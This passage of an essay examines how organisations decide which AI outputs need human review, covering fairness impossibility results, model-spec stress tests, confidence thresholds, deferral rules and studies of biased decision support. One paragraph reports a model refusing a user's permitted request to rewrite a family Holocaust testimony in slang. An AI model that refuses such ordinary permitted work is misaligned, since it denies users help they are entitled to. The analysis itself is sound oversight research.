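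Courts also turn individual judgements into rules. A later court follows an earlier decision unless it finds a relevant difference, and Hart noted that English courts had in this way produced a vast number of rules as definite as any statute. A company could likewise record each reviewer's decision with reasons and apply it to later cases of the same kind. Its reviewers would probably see fewer cases each year, but there would always be some, because new cases differ from old ones and someone must decide whether the difference matters. Hart's argument therefore supports human review of new kinds of case, with rules for the rest. Fuller's truck is harder to handle this way, because it looks like an ordinary case until somebody asks what the rule is for.

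### Fairness measures that conflict

A drafter who distrusts general words may use numbers instead. Suppose a lender uses a score to flag people likely to default and applies it to 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will default | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Defaulters whom the score flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
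| Reliable people whom the score wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The score catches the same share of defaulters in each group, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in each. But a reliable person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

This is not a defect of one particular score. Let p be the share of a group who default, c the share of defaulters whom the score catches, and v the share of flags that are right. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so the share of reliable people whom the score wrongly flags is

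p/(1 − p) × c × (1 − v)/v.

With c and v both at 0.8, the rate of false flags is 1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% in A and 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 5% in B. If c and v are equal across groups but p differs, the rates of false flags must also differ, unless the score makes no false flags or catches nobody. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) demonstrated this conflict for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

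The lender could equalise the rates of false flags by flagging 12 more reliable people in B, which would raise the rate there to 16 of 80, or 20%. This would benefit nobody in A, and only half the flags in B would be right, against 80% in A. The lender could instead flag fewer people in A, but this would let more future defaulters through. Reliable people in A have good reason to want equal rates of false flags, while a loan officer has good reason to want a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. Software can calculate these figures, but no software test can establish which kind of equality matters most.

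The problem also affects scores that give probabilities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three fairness conditions. *Calibration* means that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% default, and likewise for every other score. The two *balance* conditions are that people who default have the same average score in both groups, and that people who repay do too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal default rates.

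A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its reliable people and y the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). In group A, x must equal 1 − y. In group B, it must equal a quarter of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Nearly meeting all three conditions likewise requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates.

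The theorem explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants, while its defenders found that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true, and some such conflict was unavoidable because the groups had different reoffending rates and the predictions were imperfect.

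Replacing the software with people would not help, because the result applies equally to human decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A reviewer would also struggle to notice the problem, since one applicant's file contains no error rate. The conflict is a reason for the lender to choose a measure openly and defend it, much as the designers of the UK's liver score had to choose a time horizon, but not a reason to have someone review every loan.

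### Why European law has no single fairness test

European discrimination law leaves much of this choice to judges, although a legislature could in principle make it for everyone. A practice that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a suitable and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A judge has to decide whom to compare, how much disadvantage is too much, and whether the lender had a less harmful alternative. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examined European and national case law and concluded that automating such assessments may be impossible, because the law by design gives no fixed framework for testing AI systems. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness measures with the reasoning of the EU's highest court and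 adds that both often leave their assumptions about values unstated.

This argument concerns current law, which a legislature could replace with a numerical test. Companies would then know exactly what the law required, but the test could lead to the blind decisions that Hart described. Wachter and colleagues still want to build fairness into automated systems as far as possible, with a consistent procedure for assessing discrimination that leaves room for judges to consider context. A judge who hears a challenge months later is a different safeguard from an employee who approves each loan, and the law's expectations of that employee are a separate question.

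### Stress-testing a written specification

AI companies have made some of the most ambitious recent attempts to write values down. A *model specification* is a document that describes how a company wants its language models to behave. It can combine broad principles with detailed rules and examples, and a model can interpret it in context, so it avoids many of the weaknesses of a crude checklist.

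*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the values in such documents conflict. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that forced a trade-off between the values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters, without a moral. The researchers then added versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values, which gave them more than 410,000 scenarios, and analysed about 300,000 of these.

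Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured), and an automated process scored the answers. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

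Different companies may want different things from their models, so these totals do not show that any specification failed. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because OpenAI trained them all to follow the same specification. Three AI graders judged each answer against the specification, and the majority verdict counted. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five answers passed in 76.1% and all five failed in 1.1%. In 1,000 scenarios that strongly divided the models, all five passed in 17.9% and all five failed in 5.1%. If five quite different answers all break the rules, it may be that no answer can comply. Zhang and colleagues found that refusing a risky research question could violate a principle of assuming good intentions, while answering it could violate a safety principle.

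The graders often disagreed about what the specification required. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. If each verdict was either pass or fail, these figures imply that all three graders agreed on about 58% of the answers. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. Google's Gemini gave the refusal a pass, on the grounds that a conscientious employee may politely push back. Claude gave it a fail, because the specification allows users to transform their own material.

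The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the results do not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may apply a specification more consistently. The 76.1% is also encouraging for supporters of written rules, since all five models usually passed even though every scenario contained a conflict. Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement as a guide to where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples. Testing can uncover ethical questions before users complain, but someone then has to answer them. Before adding a rule about Holocaust testimony, for example, a drafter has to decide whether respect for its gravity matters more than a descendant's wish to share it with friends.

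### When human judgement makes things worse

A fair comparison between rules and human judgement has to count the flaws of both. Careful people often disagree, as the three annotators of everyday moral dilemmas did. A person with the power to make exceptions may also make them for herself or her friends. Dancy accepts that such special pleading is a worry, because one can always find some difference between the present case and one where the duty is plain.

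Even an honest and careful reviewer can do more harm than good if exceptions are rare. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that a rule gets 980 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer spots 80% of the rule's errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. She corrects 16 of the 20 errors and spoils 49 good decisions, so errors rise from 20 to 53. If the rule had been wrong in 200 cases, she would have corrected 160 and spoiled 40, and errors would have fallen to 80. At these rates, she improves on the rule only if it fails in more than about 6% of cases. That break-even point is lower if a missed exception does much more harm than an unnecessary one.

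McDowell and Dancy could accept this arithmetic. They describe how a morally competent person judges, and nothing in their work guarantees that an organisation will hire such people or give them enough time. Their arguments support case-by-case review where exceptions are common, hard to list and fairly easy for a good reviewer to recognise. Deciding whether to take a child away from her parents is a plausible example, unlike fining someone for an overdue library book.

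### Decisions that people owe to one another

The arguments so far support human review only if it leads to better decisions. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people owe it to one another to make some decisions themselves, even if the machine's answer is correct. Her main examples are high-stakes decisions by someone with a duty to a particular person, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor choosing a patient's treatment.

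The judge owes the defendant what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, which people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. To show it, she has to endorse the sentence for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for his life, and take responsibility for it. This is what Susienka means by bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reads out a computer's sentence has not done this, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence. Susienka thinks the judge loses something too, because people who hand over hard decisions may stop asking whether the laws behind them are right, and come to feel that they have no part in shaping their society.

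Susienka argues that an unbiased machine would treat people the same without recognising any of them, in reply to the possible objection that equal treatment would show them respect. She also doubts that AI systems could bear the moral weight themselves, because she thinks they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the vulnerability that humans share.

Her argument is most persuasive for a prison sentence, which is partly a message from a community to one of its members. It is less persuasive when a person mainly needs the right answer. If software recommended the wrong treatment for 20 in 1,000 patients, and doctors working alone chose wrongly for 40, a hospital that banned the software would give 20 more patients in every 1,000 the wrong treatment. Few of those patients would think that recognition made up for the error. A doctor could instead check that the software's recommendation suits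 the patient, explain it and take responsibility for it. This seems to meet Susienka's condition, since she objects to people who report an AI's conclusion without endorsing it.

Susienka also writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case", which goes too far. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving an operation has a better reason to agree to it than one with a 10% chance, and human doctors rely on such figures too. Software may overlook something particular about a patient, but that is a worry about accuracy, and her argument is meant to hold even when the software's answer is right.

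A human decision does not guarantee respect either, since a judge can sentence someone in two minutes without looking up. Susienka doubts that giving a person the power to override the software is enough, because that person has strong incentives to go along with it and is still distant from those affected. Her argument therefore supports letting a person make the decision, with enough time to think about it, but gives little support to a quick approval at the end of an automated process.

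She allows for exceptions, such as a defendant who would prefer an AI judge because he has suffered biased treatment. If the right to a human decision belongs to him, he can presumably give it up, and a court could satisfy it by offering a human judge to anyone who wants one. That offer would not so easily address her worry about citizens who stop exercising judgement, because this could still happen if many of them waived the right. Susienka would leave the list of protected decisions to public debate.

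For the charity with 500 grants, the conflict between fairness measures gives the board a reason to choose its priorities before anyone reads a file. If each officer chose for herself, the choices would be less visible and less consistent. Hart's argument supports sending an officer the households whose circumstances were not foreseen when the rule was written, and recording her decisions as precedents. McDowell and Dancy give the charity a reason to have her read every file, but only if the rule fails often enough and she can tell when it does. The dignity argument is weaker here than in a courtroom because the officer has no existing relationship with the families. Even so, someone at the charity should be ready to explain to household 501 why it will not receive a grant.

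## How outputs are selected for human review, and how well the selection works

A routing method can fail by releasing an output that needed human review, or by sending the charity's officer so many harmless outputs that she has no time for the rest. The charity can count both kinds of failure when checking for factual errors, but for value-laden outputs it first has to decide which ones needed review, and people may disagree about that too.

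### Lists of sensitive topics

The simplest method is a list of topics or actions that always require human review, such as deaths, children or the refusal of a benefit. Software compares each output with the list, using keywords or a classifier, then holds matches for review and releases the rest. Such a list would have caught Microsoft's poll. Lists are easy to explain, and anyone who reads one can suggest an addition.

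Lists of sensitive topics work badly when the ethical question lies in a detail that looks routine. If a hospital listed organ offers as sensitive, every offer would match, and a surgeon who read one offer would still not see the five-year limit that favours older patients.

Lists also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs raise a serious ethical question, and that the list matches 80 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives 575 outputs, of which only 14% raise a serious question. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes her about 48 hours, and the 20 serious outputs that the list missed take effect without review.

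### Thresholds on a model's confidence

An organisation can instead select outputs using the model's own confidence. The model scores each answer, for example by the probability it assigns to that answer, and a person reviews every answer that scores below a threshold. This saves time if the answers with low scores are the ones most likely to be wrong.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the result depends on the model's set-up. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. The eight set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy varied little, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs that scored below 0.99, and were therefore flagged for review, ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.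 If an office had 10,000 outputs and a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged one, the review would take 7.5 hours at the lowest rate and about 342 hours at the highest.

| | Default set-up | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy on outputs not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all errors that were flagged (calculated from the rows above) | about 65% | under 3% |

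With the default set-up, the threshold worked fairly well: a reviewer would have read about a third of the outputs and seen about two-thirds of the errors. When the model reasoned step by step, nearly every answer scored close to 1, whether or not it matched the human label. Yorke's program took the score from one position in the model's text, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. This could partly explain the high scores, and a better way of extracting the score might narrow the gap between the two set-ups.

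The task was topic coding, not ethical judgement, and Yorke observed no reviewers, so the experiment shows how much work a threshold would create but not how people would handle it. Even so, an office that compared only the accuracy of the set-ups would not have known that one of them sent almost nothing to its reviewers.

A further problem with value questions is that a model can strongly favour an answer that many people reject. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions broke a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They put each dilemma to each model 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. Earlier research had found that models were often close to evenly split on such dilemmas, but in this study newer models from most providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic,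 tended to choose the rule-breaking action less than a quarter of the time.

A company might send a dilemma to a human reviewer whenever the model gives its most common answer in fewer than 75% of runs. It would then review many of these dilemmas with an older model and far fewer with a newer one, although the dilemmas are no easier. The newer models' consistency doesn't reflect a human consensus either. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted the answers into rule-breaking, rule-following and ambiguous. The best-aligned model from each of six providers matched the human category in only 35% to 65% of cases.

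Small changes in a description can also matter. When Sauter and Schirmer added a detail, such as that the people at risk were the decision-maker's family, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A shift of that size could move a case across the threshold.

### The deferral rule

Even on factual questions, low confidence is not enough to justify a review, because the reviewer may find the same cases hard. Research on *learning to defer* therefore compares the model with the person. The basic rule sends a case to a person when

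expected loss from the model's answer > expected loss from the person's answer + cost of review.

Suppose a wrong income figure does $200 of harm and a check costs $4 of the officer's time. If the software gets a certain kind of income wrong 8% of the time and the officer gets it wrong 3% of the time, the expected cost is $16 without a check and $10 with one ($6 from her errors and $4 for her time), so she should check it. If she gets it wrong 7% of the time, the expected cost with a check is $18, and the charity should leave the case to the software. The charity can estimate these error rates from old cases in which it later established the true income.

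Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply similar reasoning to the parts of a single case. In their main example, an AI model scores a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a person then scores only a few of them. Their formula selects an aspect if human scores vary in ways that the AI scores don't predict and that remaining variation helps predict the paper's overall score. If the AI model always scores an aspect one point too high, a person's score adds little, because subtracting a point corrects the error.

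Tan and colleagues tested the formula on up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With human scores on three aspects, the predictions were almost as accurate as with all ten. The method may save less human work in practice, because the researchers had no real human scores for each aspect and used an AI model to extract scores from existing reviews.

The method uses human evaluations as the ground truth, which is reasonable for predicting what reviewers will say but less suitable for finding ethical problems. One of the ten aspects is ethics and societal impact, but if ethical concerns seldom changed reviewers' overall scores, the formula would be unlikely to select that aspect for human review. The method could then miss a serious concern that appears in one paper out of a thousand.

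The deferral rule has a deeper difficulty when the whole question is one of value. Suppose the charity's software puts household B ahead of household A, and the officer would put A first. If welfare follows the logarithmic curve, the software is right and has no loss, so under the rule the charity should not consult the officer. If welfare follows −1/Y, she is right and the software is wrong, so the charity should consult her as long as her time does not cost too much. Both losses are measured against a reference answer, so the charity would have to settle how much an extra dollar matters to a poor household before it could use the rule to decide whether to ask her about it.

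### The spread of human judgements

When a case has no reference answer, an organisation can record how several people divide over it instead of keeping only the majority view. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) warns that using a single majority label can bias results on subjective tasks. It cites agreement (kappa) of 0.27 for a set of emotion labels and 0.46 for a set of hate-speech labels, so weak agreement also occurs outside moral dilemmas.

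If the deferral rule accounts for this spread by counting an answer's loss as the share of people who would reject it, it may never send a contested case to a reviewer. Suppose 60% of people would put A first. A model that always gives the majority answer has a loss of 0.40. A reviewer picked at random would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The rule would never send her the case, even if her time were free. In general, if a share q of people hold the majority view, her loss exceeds the model's by (1 − q)(2q − 1), which is positive for every uneven split short of unanimity.

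The spread in a panel's judgements is more useful as a direct reason to escalate a case. For example, whenever more than a quarter of a panel dissents, an organisation could send the case to someone with the authority to settle it. That person would decide openly and be accountable for the decision, which is valuable even if nobody can show that it lowers the error rate.

The panel has to be reasonably large. If 20% of people would disagree with the majority, three panellists will be unanimous 52% of the time, because 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. With ten panellists, the figure falls to 11%. The organisation also has to choose whose views count, because a panel of donors may divide differently from one of people who need aid.

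Disagreement can have causes unrelated to values. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a classification that separates careless work, ambiguity and missing information from subjective differences. If panellists disagree about household A because its file doesn't state its income, the charity should find out the income. If they have all read a complete file and still disagree, more research is unlikely to help, and somebody has to choose.

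Asking ten people about every output would take more time than having the officer read them all, so software would have to predict where people will disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tried this with arguments about controversial topics. One argument for a multi-party system was that it would bring in fresh ideas. Readers might disagree about whether this appeals to equal opportunity, achievement or security.

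One study compared two ways of finding cases on which four annotators disagreed. The indirect approach predicted each annotator's labels and looked for differences, while the direct approach trained a model on whether the annotators had disagreed. Both were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant cases found, and has a maximum of 1. With the same Llama model, the indirect approach scored 0.30 and the direct approach 0.80, while random guessing scored 0.51. Software may therefore be able to find contested cases without first predicting each person's judgement. The evidence is limited, since all four annotators had a Western background and were deciding which values an argument appealed to, not whether the argument was right.

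### Disagreement among models

Because models are much cheaper to consult than people, an organisation can run a case through several models, or several set-ups of one model, release the answers they agree on and send the rest to a person. Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions that all of them answered. These were doubtful cases, as the default set-up matched the human coders on only about 40% of them, compared with 79.0% of the questions on which all eight agreed.

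However, for 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. Routing by disagreement would have released all of these without human review. The set-ups all used GPT-4o, so their agreement is unsurprising. Of the 480 labels they gave to 60 questions about public lands, 440 differed from the human label. Models from different companies might be more independent, though they could still share assumptions from similar training data.

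The human coders may have been wrong in some of these cases. One MP asked the prime minister to support women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while three set-ups chose social welfare. Both labels fit, and the choice between them affects whether domestic violence appears in the statistics as a matter for the police or for social services.

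### Who should get the kidney

Models can also give consistent answers to moral questions that divide people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Nine of the choices involved only one difference, and the other five involved several. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

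| Respondents | Answers that went to the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

Llama's 0.2% is two of its 840 answers. We should not expect one model answering 60 times to vary as much as 60 people. But the comparison is fair for routing, since an organisation that uses one model may well take its consistency as a sign that the case is easy.

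The models' consistency was a poor sign of human agreement. In another set of kidney cases, they chose the same patient as most people when one patient was better on every count and over 90% of people typically agreed. When considerations conflicted and people were divided, most models often favoured the minority's choice. Some relied almost entirely on one rule. For example, both DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.

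Dickerson and colleagues then let respondents flip a coin. People used this option in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers also offered other ways to express indecision, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney, that they were too similar, or that the respondent needed more information, but the models seldom used them.

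Training models on people's decisions helped only partly. The researchers trained four open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 14B) on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Qwen's accuracy rose from 45% to 66% when indecision was one of the possible answers. No model had expressed indecision before training, and afterwards all did so fairly often. But they missed over 75% of the responses in which people were undecided, and over 60% of their undecided answers were for cases where the person had made a choice. An organisation that used such a model to select cases for human review would get more than 15 false alarms for every ten undecided responses it found.

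This test was harder than it looks, because the models had descriptions of the patients but not of the person judging them. Suppose that a quarter of people would flip a coin in every scenario. A model that flipped a coin a quarter of the time would still miss 75% of the undecided responses, because it had no information about which people were undecided. The result is a good reason not to rely on these models to predict an individual's hesitation. They might do better at predicting which cases divide a population, which is what a routing method needs.

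Three of the same researchers later tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, including versions of Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*). People and models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, or left the decision to chance. The patients differed only in that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before giving up, and the other never had. People gave the kidney to the patient who never had the habit in 67.6% of their choices and to the other patient in 3.2%, and left the remaining 29% to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time. Models with extended reasoning chose the patient who never had the habit in only 9.4% of their answers, and models without extended reasoning did so in 24.7%.

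These models had a settled view that a decision based on the patient's habit was unfair, rating it at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged 3.9. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged that the patient was responsible for the habit but still favoured equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, in which nothing else separated the patients. They found the same preference when they called the random option a coin flip. The change therefore gives little reason to think newer models are better at recognising hard cases.

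A hospital that treated every random choice by the model as a request for help would refer almost all of the newer cases to a person and almost none of the earlier ones. It would do better to let the model distinguish between being unable to decide, lacking information and judging a lottery to be fairest.

### Stakes and reversibility

An organisation can also select outputs by how much harm a bad one could do, regardless of how difficult the case looks. It lists the actions the software can take, estimates how badly each could hurt a person and whether it could be undone, and requires human approval above a chosen level. For example, a charity can pay a missed grant the next month, but nobody can move a transplanted liver to another patient. This method catches high-confidence outputs with grave consequences, which a confidence threshold would release. Stakes are seldom the only criterion.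 OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, for instance, also depends on how likely and how imminent the violence seems.

Nowak's rule for aid is that software may queue people for review but never reject them. The rule is based only on the stakes. It treats a wrongful refusal as worse than an unnecessary review, which is sensible when a refusal could leave a family hungry. But the budget can run out before everyone in the queue has been reviewed.

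Nowak tested the software on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million, and it proposed aid for 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, 616 received no aid. These 616 had similar scores and needs to the households that did get aid, but were typically larger and more expensive to support. The software favoured small families because it ranked possible grants by benefit per dollar and counted the benefit per household.

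One household ranked 281st by moral score and lacked 97% of what it needed to live on, but got nothing because its monthly costs were $272. Another ranked 221,544th and lacked 6%, but got a grant because closing its gap cost $40 in total. The software had not formally rejected the first household. Checking everyone the budget left out, at five minutes each, would take a charity officer about 24,000 hours.

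Nowak acknowledges that reviewers must know that the queue ranks households by how cheaply aid can meet their need, not by how great the need is, and that a charity might want to add a constraint to protect larger families. The results come from a synthetic population, so they do not predict how many families a real programme would pass over. However, a real programme could easily pass over large families too, because they cost more to support. A rule about stakes should therefore cover households the software never selects as well as those it refuses.

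Selecting outputs for review by their stakes can also miss small effects that add up. No single topic label in Yorke's experiment would have justified a review, but the largest topic was government operations under five set-ups and international affairs under the other three. A minister who relied on the totals could have formed a different idea of Parliament's priorities depending on the set-up.

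### Complaints and appeals

When review depends on complaints, the output takes effect before anyone reviews it. The organisation tells the people affected, and anyone who objects can ask for a person to reconsider. Complainants often know things the designers didn't consider, as Stanford's residents did when they pointed out who was actually treating Covid patients. They also give the reviewer a specific objection to investigate, which is more helpful than a low score.

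Even people who know about a decision may lack the time or confidence to challenge it. Suppose an agency treats 100 people badly in each of two towns, and reviewers receive 30 complaints from the first town and five from the second. A manager who measured harm by complaints would conclude that the agency had done six times as much harm in the first town.

Complaints are also one-sided, because a household that gets a grant by mistake has no reason to object. Appeals work best for decisions that the organisation can reverse, since an appeal comes too late for a patient who urgently needed a liver transplant.

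### Random samples

All these methods leave outputs that nobody examines. To find out what the methods missed, an organisation can have people review a random sample of the released outputs, however ordinary they look. If reviewers would object to 1% of the released outputs, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. An organisation that finds no problems in 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, although if it released 10,000 outputs, almost 100 of them could still be objectionable.

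Random samples include few rare cases. Only 15 of the 9,061 parliamentary questions in Yorke's source were about culture, so a simple random sample of 1,200 would have included about two of them. Yorke took all 15, took 60 questions on each of most other topics, and adjusted the totals afterwards. A charity could take extra files from small groups, such as households headed by a child, and weight the results when it estimates the overall rate.

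Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should use and check AI. One British testing framework gives the example of passing a system if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A system could pass with nearly 2,000 unacceptable outputs in every 10,000, all concerning the same group of people. On value questions, an organisation should also look separately at the outputs its reviewers disagreed about.

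Other British guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and the testing framework recommends checking the triggers for passing a case to a person. Yorke found that the British and EU documents call for testing and oversight but leave many of the measures and thresholds to organisations. They do not consistently call for organisations to report how they route outputs. Some freedom is reasonable, because a hospital and a benefits office face different risks. But two offices could both say they review uncertain outputs while one reads more than 40 times as many as the other.

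### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Any of these methods can select more outputs than people have time to read. Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that proper review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time reviewers have. At five minutes per flagged output, the set-up that flagged 41.0% of Yorke's outputs would need 342 hours of review for every 10,000 outputs. An office with only 171 hours could review half of the flagged outputs properly, or give each one two and a half minutes.

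Naito cites evidence that when promotions reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Rushed decisions about fairness may get worse in the same way, but that would be harder to detect because there is no equivalent of an invalid patent to count.

Hiring helps less than one might expect if the work keeps growing by a percentage each year. Let s be the reviewers' available time divided by the time they need now, and let g be the annual growth of the work. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they run out of time after

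ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

If reviewers now have twice the time they need and the work grows by 30% a year, they will run out of time in ln(2)/ln(1.3) = 2.6 years. Doubling the staff would add another 2.6 years. A stricter threshold that permanently removed 95% of the work would add 11.4 years, but reviewers would no longer see most of the cases they now review. Cutting growth to 15% a year would extend the original 2.6 years to 5.0. Adding the same number of reviewers every year only delays the problem, because work that grows by a steady percentage eventually outgrows their capacity. Reviewers could keep up indefinitely only if their capacity grew by at least the same percentage each year as the work.

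The argument applies best where anyone can submit material. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The argument applies less to the charity, which has a fixed list of 2,000 households, but that could change if it accepted applications online and people used AI to write them.

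Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review. An office would estimate the burden of each submission from features that software can count, such as the number of pages or patent claims, and make people wait if they exceeded a cap. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with extra supervision alone. This advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect of the limits faded within about six years. Naito did not fit the model to any institution's records.

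Page count is a poor guide to moral difficulty, since a one-line request for aid can raise a harder question than a long patent application. Waiting harms a hungry family far more than it harms an inventor, and Naito accepts that delays and unequal burdens are serious ethical problems. A charity might reasonably limit duplicate applications while refusing to make anyone wait because their case is complicated.

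An office that can neither hire more reviewers nor limit submissions could lower the confidence threshold below which outputs are flagged until its staff can handle the queue. It could still truthfully report that a person had carefully read every flagged output, even though more contested cases were taking effect without review. To notice those cases, it would have to reserve some reviewer hours for random samples of unflagged outputs, however long the queue becomes.

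## Experiments on the people who review

Sending a difficult output to a reviewer helps only if she changes it when she should. Some researchers have tested this by building a bias into an AI system and measuring how much people corrected it. Others have given people advice on moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer and measured how much the advice changed their judgements.

### Hiring and lending with a biased system

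Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair for a job or a loan.

The applicants were real people who had done two tasks earlier in the year. They had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a profitable loan to return to the lender. The researchers paid the recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right, and the bankers according to how much one of their chosen borrowers had paid back.

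About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The rest saw grades from one of two kinds of system, with a breakdown by age, education, income, interview score, nationality and gender. The "generic" system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told people who used the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

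Despite this warning, people were as likely to follow the generic system as others were to follow the fair one. Neither group followed its system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

We would see a rate of 55% if people followed the AI in 10% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest. Even an influence this small can reverse an overall result if it always favours the same side. Suppose recruiters would choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman. If they let a system that always prefers the man decide 10% of the pairs, and decide the others as before, they will choose the woman in only 468.

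In the study, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians when they worked without AI. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women as well as Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow software even when doing so would help, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either system completely. Their own preferences for one gender or nationality affected their choices equally with or without an AI. Human review therefore let in some of the generic system's bias and added the reviewers' own bias to recommendations that ignored gender and nationality.

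The design did make discrimination tempting. The generic systems were about 92% accurate at predicting performance and the fair ones about 85%, although the researchers had no separate test data to confirm these figures. They also rewarded participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally. The study is therefore a weak test of what reviewers could do if preventing discrimination were their main task, though it better reflects a job in which the employer mainly wants results.

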